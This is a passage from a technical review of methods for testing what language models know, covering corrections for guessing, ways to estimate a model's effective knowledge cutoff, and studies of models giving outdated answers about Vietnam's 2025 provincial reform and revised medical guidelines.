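The evaluator also needs a comparison run with an irrelevant fact of similar length. If that run corrects eight of the 100 answers, about eight of the 50 corrected with the right fact may be due to chance, though nobody can tell which eight. Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy, as when the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model's score on supported Natural Questions fell from about 23% to 19% after an unhelpful passage was added to the prompt. Even a relevant fact may turn some right answers wrong, so the evaluator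 should also repeat some questions that the model first answered correctly.

### Correct answers that come from guessing

A lucky guess gives a model credit for a fact or an inference it may not have. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can estimate the effect. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its accuracy A is k + (1 − k)g, so

$$k=\frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

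This correction lowers the 91.8% average on the clinical true-or-false checks to about 84%, and the 31.9% average in KnowledgeBerg, with nine options, to about 23%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out some of the options will guess better than chance, so its corrected score will still be too high.

A model can also guess the right answer to an open question. One that has stored only that Gallagher was in his late teens when Oasis started has a fair chance of answering 18. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "United States" because that name and "Scarlett Johansson" often appear together, without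 recalling her birth year or that year's host. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that in up to 18% of cases, models answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the two-step question. Models also sometimes got the two-step question right without answering its sub-questions correctly. An evaluator who looks only at wrong final answers will miss these cases.

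Invented facts rule out most of these shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining them. When the models did not write out the steps, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore overstate a model's difficulty with real ones, so evaluators should use both kinds.

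### The most useful combination of tests

An evaluator learns the most by both asking the model for the facts separately and supplying them with the question. The evaluator runs both tests on the same set of questions the model got wrong, with several wordings and several attempts, and lets the model think before answering in both.

| Facts asked separately | Question with facts supplied | Likely cause |
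|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model did not recall the facts while answering, or did not see that it needed them |
| Right | Wrong | Faulty reasoning |
| Wrong | Right | A missing fact, or one the model can't recall |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both an unavailable fact and faulty reasoning, or a faulty question |

The test should mix the supplied facts with other true facts about the same subject, such as the release dates of Oasis albums, so that the prompt doesn't reveal which ones matter. Open questions are better than multiple choice.

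When both tests succeed, a further hint can name the needed facts without supplying them: "Consider when Gallagher was born and when the gig took place." If this corrects the answer, the model probably had the dates but hadn't identified them as necessary. If only the dates themselves help, the model can recall them when asked directly but not while working on the longer question.

When the model fails the separate questions but succeeds when given the facts, the evaluator still has to find out whether the facts are missing or unrecalled. The encoding tasks from WikiProfile can detect some stored facts that the questions miss. If the model fails those tasks too, and a search of an open model's training text finds no trace of the fact, it is very probably missing. For a closed model, the evaluator can only report that none of the tests detected the fact.

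## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

A fact may be missing from a model because it is newer than the training data. An evaluator has to know when the model's knowledge ends to recognize these cases. The evaluator can use the declared cutoff, the date the model gives when asked, or the effective cutoff found by testing. These dates can be years apart. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a declared cutoff in mid-2024, gives September 2021 when asked, and in one test did much worse on events after September 2023.

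### Why the dates differ

Declared cutoffs can refer to different things. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a cutoff of February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole. Post-training can also add text newer than the pretraining data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the pretraining data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra run to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

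A model's statement of its cutoff is weaker evidence. Pretraining text contains little about the model being trained, so the model either learns a date in post-training or repeats another model's. For example, gpt-oss-120b may have picked up the date September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, from text by or about GPT-3.5.

The effective cutoff depends on how much the training data contain about each period, and also on which facts the test covers.

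### Perplexity on dated versions of a page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it without seeing the training data. The method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text of N words:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Text that closely resembles the training data gets a lower value. The procedure has four steps:

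1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collect the version of each page from every month between April 2016 and April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, the lowest point was March 2020. For the RedPajama model, it was mid-2019, although its training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

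The RedPajama data are public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in them came from versions older than 2023. Other websites copy Wikipedia pages and leave them unchanged for years, so a web crawl from 2023 contains many old versions. Software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Training on each copy moves the model's parameters toward that copy's wording, so many old copies have more effect than one new one.

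The method therefore finds the version of a page that the model has learned best, which may be much older than the newest facts it has stored. It also requires the probability the model assigns to every word, so outsiders can use it mainly on open models.

### Questions about unpredictable news

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used only a model's answers to find the date at which its knowledge ends. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft roughly 8,400 questions from them. By hand, they then selected 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered in advance, about seven for each week. A question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, would qualify, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo would not.

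The model under test answers every question, and "I don't know" is an allowed answer. A grader model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how well it matches the answer key. On 500 questions, the grader model's kappa was 0.81 with one human grader and 0.83 with another.

An algorithm called PELT then looks for sudden drops in the scores over time. It divides the series into segments and compares each score with the average of its segment. In a simple version, it chooses the division that minimizes

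$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{t}(x_t-\bar{x})^2+\beta m$$

where x_t is a score, x̄ is the average of its segment, m is the number of breaks and β is a penalty for each break. Suppose a model's average scores over eight months are 1.6, 1.7, 1.5, 1.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Break | Squared differences | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 0 | 3.42 |
| After month 3 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 1.89 |
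| After month 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| After month 5 | 1.18 | 0.5 | 1.68 |

The break after month 4 has the lowest total. A second break could subtract at most 0.04 from that total but would add another penalty of 0.5, so the algorithm reports only one. With a penalty close to zero, it would also report breaks between months that differ only by noise.

These are the results for four models.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own statement | Drops found |
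|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |

Grok 4 is the clearest case. Its average score was about 1.7 until late 2024, when the score fell sharply and the share of refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Its declared cutoff was about right, but the cutoff given in the model's own output was a year too early.

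Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer text. Their results for other models make this doubtful, because the scores of at least 11 models from nine developers first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. More probably, the questions became harder at that point, or less news text was available to everyone from then on.

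The early boundary of gpt-oss-120b could have a similar cause, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models also have a drop dated September 3, 2023. But gpt-oss-120b's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, a much larger relative fall than Sonnet 4's first drop. The model already knew little about recent news, so a modest decline in coverage may have removed most of what it did know.

### Newer measurements

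In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) test models released as recently as October 2026. They use 9,000 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and US economies and markets, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question has four options, and models cannot abstain. They fit a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level, rather than looking for a sudden drop. They call the first month at the low level the boundary, and check its stability by repeating the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions.

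| Model | Declared cutoff | Boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apr 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 16, 2026 | June 2026 | Mar–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | Mar–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Mar–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | July 2024–Apr 2025 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | none found | Mar 2026 | Feb–June 2026 |

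Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's declared cutoffs are conservative by two months for Astra and four for Sol. This slightly overstates the gap, because the boundary is the first month without the extra knowledge. A model whose knowledge ended on April 30 should have its boundary in May, so Astra's boundary is only one month late. Sol's is about three months late, but its resampled dates go back to March, which would fit the declared cutoff. The result for Astra is firmer, and OpenAI discloses that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026.

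For Haiku 5.5, the boundary matches the declared cutoff of June 2026 exactly, but the model's accuracy started to decline eight months earlier, in October 2025. A user who relies on the declared cutoff would expect the model to know more about those eight months than it does.

The boundary also varies by subject. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for overall market movements and June for industries. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear decline only on questions about the economy and public policy. This could be because some of the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as Google warns, but the model also scored only about 10 points above chance overall, which leaves little room for a decline.

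The study includes an important check on question difficulty. Four older Qwen2.5 models answered the same questions, having been released before the events they covered. From the first four months to the last four of the period used for Astra, their average accuracy fell by 3.9 points, while Astra's fell by 50.2. The later questions were therefore not much harder to guess. LLMLagBench reports no such comparison, though one could help explain the shared drop in February 2023.

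### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Accuracy can drop before the training data end, because thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff can produce a gradual decline like Haiku 5.5's. Older control models can't rule out this explanation, because they have no information about either the earlier or the later events. Evaluators could test it by comparing events that had received equal coverage by the declared cutoff. If accuracy still fell toward the cutoff, thin coverage would not be the whole explanation.

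Trained refusals can also look like ignorance. Li and colleagues gave five models the same 1,800 questions from 2026 with and without the option to abstain. With the option, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 96.4% of its answers and scored 3.5%. Without it, Astra scored 53.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. From the first score alone, Astra would have seemed to know almost nothing about 2026.

LLMLagBench lets models refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions about events before February 2023 and averaged 1.25 points. In the next period, it refused 46.8% and averaged 0.93. If refusals scored zero, its average on the questions it answered works out to 1.75 in both periods, so the first drop comes entirely from more frequent refusals. The model may have known fewer of the later facts and correctly declined, or become more cautious about recent dates. Refusals explain much less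 of the drop for gpt-oss-120b, whose average on answered questions fell from about 0.77 to 0.28.

A model may also have some knowledge of events after its declared cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023, when the US and Chinese presidents met in 2023. It replied that it knew of no meeting. When its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The researchers caution that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

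Even a well-measured boundary applies only to the kind of fact tested. Llama 3.3 70B has a declared cutoff of December 2023. LLMLagBench found drops in its knowledge at February and September 2023, but a test on prices and economic figures put the end of its knowledge in mid-2021. The model may have learned major news stories from long after the last monthly figures it retained.

### What year a model takes it to be

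The year a model treats as the present might offer a simpler way to find its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that year in two ways. The first is to have the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If "was" and "were" are more likely to come next than "is", "are" and "will", the model treats that year as past. The model's current year by verb tense is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are more likely. The second is to ask the model directly what year it is.

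For 13 models without post-training, the year estimated from verb tense was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average, while the perplexity method was off by 2.7 years. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which is meant to find the version of a page that a model absorbed best, not the last date in the data. Verb tense gives only a rough date. A version of the test that also names the month gave January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, five years after its training data end.

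The year a model states comes from post-training. Before post-training, OLMo 2 7B gave various years, averaging 2016. Afterward, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts. Its training data did end in 2023, but 2023 was also the most common year in its post-training data, so the model may have learned to give that answer regardless of what it knows.

Instructions also affect the year a model states far more than the year its verb tenses imply. When a system prompt named another year, the stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of 351 cases, while the year implied by verb tense matched in only 1.7%. A model can therefore give today's date correctly while its use of tense still reflects its training period.

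### Whether models know which dated facts they know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models know with what they claim to know. It uses 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026: economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. A model is first asked to choose the correct value from a short list. In a separate question, it chooses a value and a statement that it either knows the answer or is guessing. The accuracy figures exclude numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

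GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 76% of the facts but said it knew only 38%. Among the facts it said it did not know, it chose correctly for 61%, compared with about 27% expected by chance. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct one, $55.51.

Part of this gap comes from the format. A model can recognize a price among four options without being able to produce it, and saying "I know this value" claims more than picking the most likely option does. The claims were also informative, since GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it said it knew.

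Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters longer. This result held when Qian and colleagues changed the threshold for deciding when knowledge and claims end. For GPT-4o, the same change widened the gap between those two dates from one quarter to six, so its dates are much less certain.

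### Why forecasting tests need a reliable cutoff

If a model's knowledge ends before its declared cutoff, people who want current information are misled. Knowledge that extends past the cutoff is a problem for researchers who test forecasting. They often use backtests, in which a model predicts events that have already happened, because waiting to see whether real forecasts come true takes months or years. If the model has stored the outcomes, the backtest measures its memory rather than its ability to forecast.

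Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. When Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each fact, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Within the period it knew about, 82% of the answers it labeled predictions were correct. For later months, its accuracy was 39%. Discarding the facts that a model says it knows doesn't work well either, because GPT-5 still got 75% of the remaining ones right.

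Such instructions fail most often when later knowledge matters only indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with pretended cutoffs. The models gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date about 82.5% of the time when asked directly about something that had changed, but 19.2% of the time when a later event only influenced the answer. With a pretended cutoff of 2018, for instance, a model should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff. Models that reason before answering did better, and DeepSeek-R1 reached about 72%.

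*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the instructions by having the model first restate its pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72% to 89.5% on questions about whether a historical event had ever occurred. Failing on about a tenth of questions is still too much for a backtest, where knowing a few outcomes in advance can decide which model looks best.

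How much stored outcomes distort a backtest depends on the task. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings from memory. It was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% for those after the boundary. But when it had to forecast earnings from documents available at the time, its errors did not clearly grow more between these periods than an older control model's. In a test of ranking US shares and funds by expected return, all four models did worse relative to the control model after their boundaries than before their knowledge began to decline. Three went from slightly ahead of the control to behind it. GPT-5.6 Luna started behind and fell further behind, though this could be due to chance. The later period was only three months long for every model except Qwen3.8, so market conditions may have contributed.

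Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the declared cutoff and the first test question. The safest choice is to use only events after the model's release, if the developer doesn't change the model or put newer facts in its system prompt. But this leaves little test material. For a model released in October 2026, there are less than two months of events to use by early December.

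### What developers could disclose

A single date cannot adequately describe where knowledge ends in models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. A developer could instead publish how much training text describes events from each month, separately for major subjects and for pretraining and post-training. Document dates are not enough to produce these figures, because a page saved in 2024 may contain only text from 2019.

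If gpt-oss-120b's training data contain plenty of text about events from late 2023 and early 2024, the model failed to learn or recall it. If they contain very little, the declared cutoff reflects only a few late documents. For Sonnet 4, monthly figures for the amount of news text in the training data would show whether it fell after February 2023. Anthropic would also have to disclose whether post-training taught the model to decline questions about recent events, since this could produce the same pattern even if the amount of news text stayed the same.

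Outsiders can already check this for models with open training data, such as Olmo 3. Developers who keep their data private could let an independent evaluator count the documents that mention the events in a test. The evaluator could also use the count to check whether the method for finding the boundary works, which matters for the many models whose developers disclose nothing.

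## When a model gives the old answer although it knows the new one

Training text covers many years, so a model can store both an old fact and the one that replaced it. A model that has learned that Oasis broke up and later reunited may still answer that the band no longer exists. A plain question about a changed fact can therefore make the model's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does.

To recognize such cases, an evaluator has to show that the model can give the new answer, then check whether it gives it without a hint.

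### A reform that changed thousands of facts at once

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 by merging 52 of them into 23 and leaving 11 unchanged. It also abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards, towns and rural communes from 10,035 to 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the official conversion table and fixed templates to create 7,995 questions about the reform.

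Where the answer changed, the dataset almost always stores the old answer too, so a grader can tell outdated answers from other errors. Units that the reform left untouched serve as controls, such as the ward of Mù Cả in Lai Châu, which kept both its name and its province.

Seven small models that had not learned of the reform correctly answered 73 to 91% of the control questions, which were about wards like Mù Cả. When both the ward and its province had changed, they got at most 1% right and gave the old answer 88 to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that their errors were outdated facts, but weaker evidence that they know Vietnamese geography, because the control questions name the ward and a model can often just repeat it.

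### One address in three wordings

The main experiment tested 67 models with short questions that differed only in their opening words. One example concerns the commune of Hòa Hiệp, whose province, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, became part of Ho Chi Minh City.

| Hint | Question, in English |
|---|---|
| None | Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in? |
| Date | As of [a month after the reform], which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in? |
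| Reform | After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units, which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in? |

The correct answer to every question is Ho Chi Minh City. A model that answers "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu" to the plain question and "Ho Chi Minh City" to the others has probably stored the change but does not use it unprompted.

Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 such addresses when the question named the reform. Twenty models met this threshold. When the question contained no hint, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this share to 100% for six of the 20 models but helped some others much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for about 1% of the addresses with no hint, 20% with a date and 78%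 with the reform named.

The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are, because an answer that names both provinces doesn't count as correct. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province 2% of the time, but 86% of its answers mentioned it, usually after the old one. A user who reads such an answer learns about the change. Giving only the old province is a more serious failure, and the 14 models did so in 14% to 100% of their plain answers.

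A model might also reasonably give the old answer because the question mentions a district that no longer exists, so it could be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen instead asked about wards by their new names, without a district, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first 85 to 93% of the time, so those two models seem to follow the wording of the question. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%.

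A model can also know that provinces were merged without applying the change to particular places. GPT-6 correctly named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had been absorbed into one with a different name, even without a hint, but it is among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province for an address. The question about a whole province is easier in one respect, because the old answer would just repeat the name in the question.

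Thinking did not reliably help. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 thought before answering the plain question, the share of its answers that named only the new province fell from 51% to 9%, and many answers named both provinces, with the old one first.

### Whether a hint reveals knowledge or prompts a guess

Naming the reform reveals that something changed, so a model that never learned the details could guess that a province merged with its neighbor. MiniMax-M3 did not pass the test for knowing the reform, but its accuracy rose from 0 to 43% when the question named the reform. When the question gave only a date, accuracy stayed at 1 to 8% for this model and two others with similar gains.

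A date is therefore better evidence that a model has stored the change. The MiniMax-M3 result also means that part of a score just above the 50% threshold may come from guessing.

Some models make the opposite error and give a new answer for places that did not change. Under either hint, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some wards into a neighboring province although their province had stayed the same, which lowered their scores on these control places by 18 to 21 percentage points. Scores for GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and most of the Claude models that knew the reform fell by at most three points. Without these controls, an evaluator would give Kimi-K3 credit for every new name it produced, including those that came from a general tendency to change the answer.

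Some of the update was also missing. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could give the new province for 68 to 84% of the wards in absorbed provinces, but the new name for at most 4% of the renamed wards. These models need more training text or a lookup to give the new ward names, but adding a date to the question may be enough to get the new province.

The test shows that many current models can give an old fact even when they have the new one available. It can't show how often models give outdated answers in general, because it covers one reform in one language and the 80 addresses come from only 24 of the old provinces.

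### Where to put the date

Many chat products already give the model today's date in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this is enough to prevent outdated answers. They used 80 addresses that left out the old province's name, so a model had to recall the name rather than copy it. The table shows how often the answers named only the old province.

| Position of the date | Without thinking | With thinking |
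|---|---|---|
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6 Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

For GPT-6 without thinking, replacing today's date in the system prompt with an "as of" phrase in the question cut the rate of old answers by 74 points. The change in wording explains only part of this drop, since the same sentence, "Today is ...", also worked better in the question than in the system prompt for six of the eight models. The researchers designed these comparisons after seeing the main results, and each is a single run. However, a larger set of 300 addresses showed the same pattern in all six models tested.

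A tool that provides the date did not solve the problem either. With thinking turned off, five of six models never used it. When the researchers put the date in an earlier message or a tool result, 69 to 99% of the answers still named only the old province.

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) partly explain why a date in the question works. They gave four open models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right club depends on the year. They then took the model's hidden state at the end of the player's name in a prompt with one year and copied it into the same prompt with a different year. This made the club from the copied year more likely and the other year's club less likely, and hardly affected the player's remaining clubs. The year had therefore changed how the model represented that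 particular player.

Blocking the connection from the year to the last word of the prompt also reduced the correct answer's probability, so the year affects the answer directly as well as through the name. A date in the system prompt could in principle do the same, but Niwa and colleagues tested only years that came just before the name, and only facts that the models already answered correctly for at least two years.

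A model may instead treat a date in the system prompt as information about today rather than as part of the question. This would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a system prompt easily changes the year a model states but hardly affects which verb tense it uses.

### When old and new pages are both in the prompt

Looking up facts helps a model less if the search returns pages from both before and after the change. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages dated before and after the reform, which they took from old versions of Wikipedia pages or generated from the official tables.

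With only the new passage, the seven small models answered 71 to 98% of the questions correctly and gave outdated answers to 2 to 19%. Adding an old passage of the same kind raised the outdated share to 14 to 30%. Printing the date above each passage lowered that share by at most four percentage points. The five models in this experiment that knew the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time.

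Stored knowledge may help a model choose between conflicting pages, but those five models are also larger or come from other developers, and either could explain the difference. Real pages may be harder for models than these passages, because for 79% of the questions the new passage was generated text that states the change plainly.

### The same preference in models without post-training

The tendency to give the old answer could come from pretraining or post-training. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They used 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach.

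They scored each of the two names by its average log-probability per token (the negative logarithm of perplexity) after a question such as "Who is the head coach of ...?". They did not ask the models to write an answer.

A case counted as a conflict if the earlier office-holder scored higher on the plain question, the later one scored higher when the question included a date, and that later office-holder's score was at least −3. This threshold is an average probability of about 5% per token, so a case could count even if the model did not reliably produce the later name.

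Among the cases where the later name reached the threshold, 4.1 to 10.3% were conflicts, depending on the model. Changing the date prefix moved the later name ahead in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, while instructing the model to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42%.

The researchers selected these cases partly because a date reversed the model's preference, so the 61 to 81% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The total counts are more informative. In every model, the earlier office-holder scored higher in 53 to 54% of all cases, which is close to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 4,700 cases, of which only 596 were conflicts. For most of the rest, the experiment gives no evidence that the model had a usable version of the newer fact.

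The low rate is compatible with the results from Vietnam, which come from mostly much larger models that had passed a test of the reform. Hossain and colleagues show that the preference can exist before any post-training. They also reversed it in 72 to 85% of the conflicts by copying a hidden state from the dated question into the plain one.

Conflicts were hard to find without testing both questions, and an internal probe that used only the plain question did little better than chance. Of the 1,287 cases that at least one model got wrong in this way, only six were common to all four models, so evaluators can't rely on one list of risky facts for every model.

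### Medical verdicts that changed

Outdated answers in medicine can lead to the wrong treatment. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) presents 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane found too little evidence to determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence supported a small benefit.

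Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They chose the outdated label for 32 to 41% of the claims. GPT-4o's answers matched the old labels slightly better than the latest ones (F1 scores of 34.1 and 31.1), while Llama 3.3 70B's answers matched the latest labels better (34.1, against 26.7 for the old).

These numbers are weak evidence that the models had memorized old verdicts, because picking one of three labels at random would match the outdated one a third of the time. "Not enough evidence" was the old verdict for 46% of the questions but the latest verdict for only 31%, so a cautious model that chose this label whenever it didn't know the answer would also appear to favor old verdicts.

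Vladika and colleagues found that OLMo 2's public training text mentions earlier reviews more often than later ones, which makes a bias toward older findings plausible. But their test has no dated version of the questions, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks the new verdict from one that has stored it but doesn't use it.

### Questions from successive guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a better way to recognize outdated answers. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions is about a difference between an older and a newer version of a guideline. The options include the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives that match neither, and "I don't know".

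One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and diabetes. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she isn't obese because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement and diabetes lead to a diagnosis of clinical obesity.

| Model | Newer | Older | Two alternatives together | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
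| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it picked the older recommendation five times as often as the other two together. If it had guessed blindly among the three, it would have picked the older one only about half as often as the other two together, so the older guideline did influence its answers.

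However, every question names the guideline and its year, so the errors can't show what a model would recommend to a user who only describes a patient.

When the question named the older guideline instead, the models' accuracy was only 25 to 54% of what it had been for the newer one. This seems to conflict with the preference for old facts in the other studies, but the answer options may be partly responsible. In one published example, the newer recommendation is by far the longest and most detailed option, and even a model with three billion parameters chose it more than half the time. Open-ended questions would avoid this problem.

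Search tools had mixed effects. With one set of tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on newer guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on older ones. With another set, its accuracy on newer guidelines fell by about three points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline, but the researchers suspect that other pages it found conflicted with it.

### Recommendations with the revision supplied

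Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, also gave models the new evidence. Their set contains 1,709 changed recommendations and three versions of the task. In one, the model receives the old recommendation and supporting text from the updated guideline, and in another it receives only the old recommendation. The third, closed-book version names only the clinical topic and asks for current guidance.

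The main results come from the version with full evidence. A grader model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the revision.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

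Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen's answers and found a similar gap, with 92.3% reflecting the change and 52.0% including all of it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong, not just missing detail.

Old knowledge explains few of Qwen's flawed answers, since only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated guidance while 41.5% were incomplete. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the outdated share to 4.3% but did not clearly increase the share of complete answers. Even the outdated guidance may not have come from memory, because the prompt contained the old recommendation.

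Since the model was given the new evidence, these errors can't be due to missing access to the guideline. They show only how well a model applies a revision it can read. The other two versions of the task could help show whether it uses a revision it has stored. If a model gives the revised recommendation when it sees only the topic, but gives the old one after reading the old text, then it knew the revision and the old text misled it.

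### How to word a test before release

None of the medical tests asks about the same recommendation both with and without a date, so none can show how often a model has the new guidance and doesn't use it. An evaluator could do this with four versions of each question. For the Korean patient, they might be:

1. **Plain:** "A woman in Korea has these measurements. Does she meet the criteria for obesity?"
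2. **Dated:** "As of December 2026, does she meet the criteria for obesity in Korea?"
3. **Guideline named:** "Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline, does she meet the criteria?"
4. **Text supplied:** the plain question with the relevant part of the 2024 guideline.

If the model gives the old answer to the plain question and the new one to the dated question, it has probably stored the revision but doesn't use it by default. If it gives the new answer only when the question names the guideline, it may have stored the revision without linking it to current practice. Like the earlier tests with supplied facts, the version that includes the guideline's text distinguishes a missing or unrecalled revision from trouble applying the guideline.

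The share of known changes that a model leaves unused is

$$U=\frac{\text{facts with an old plain answer and a new dated answer}}{\text{facts with a new dated answer}}$$

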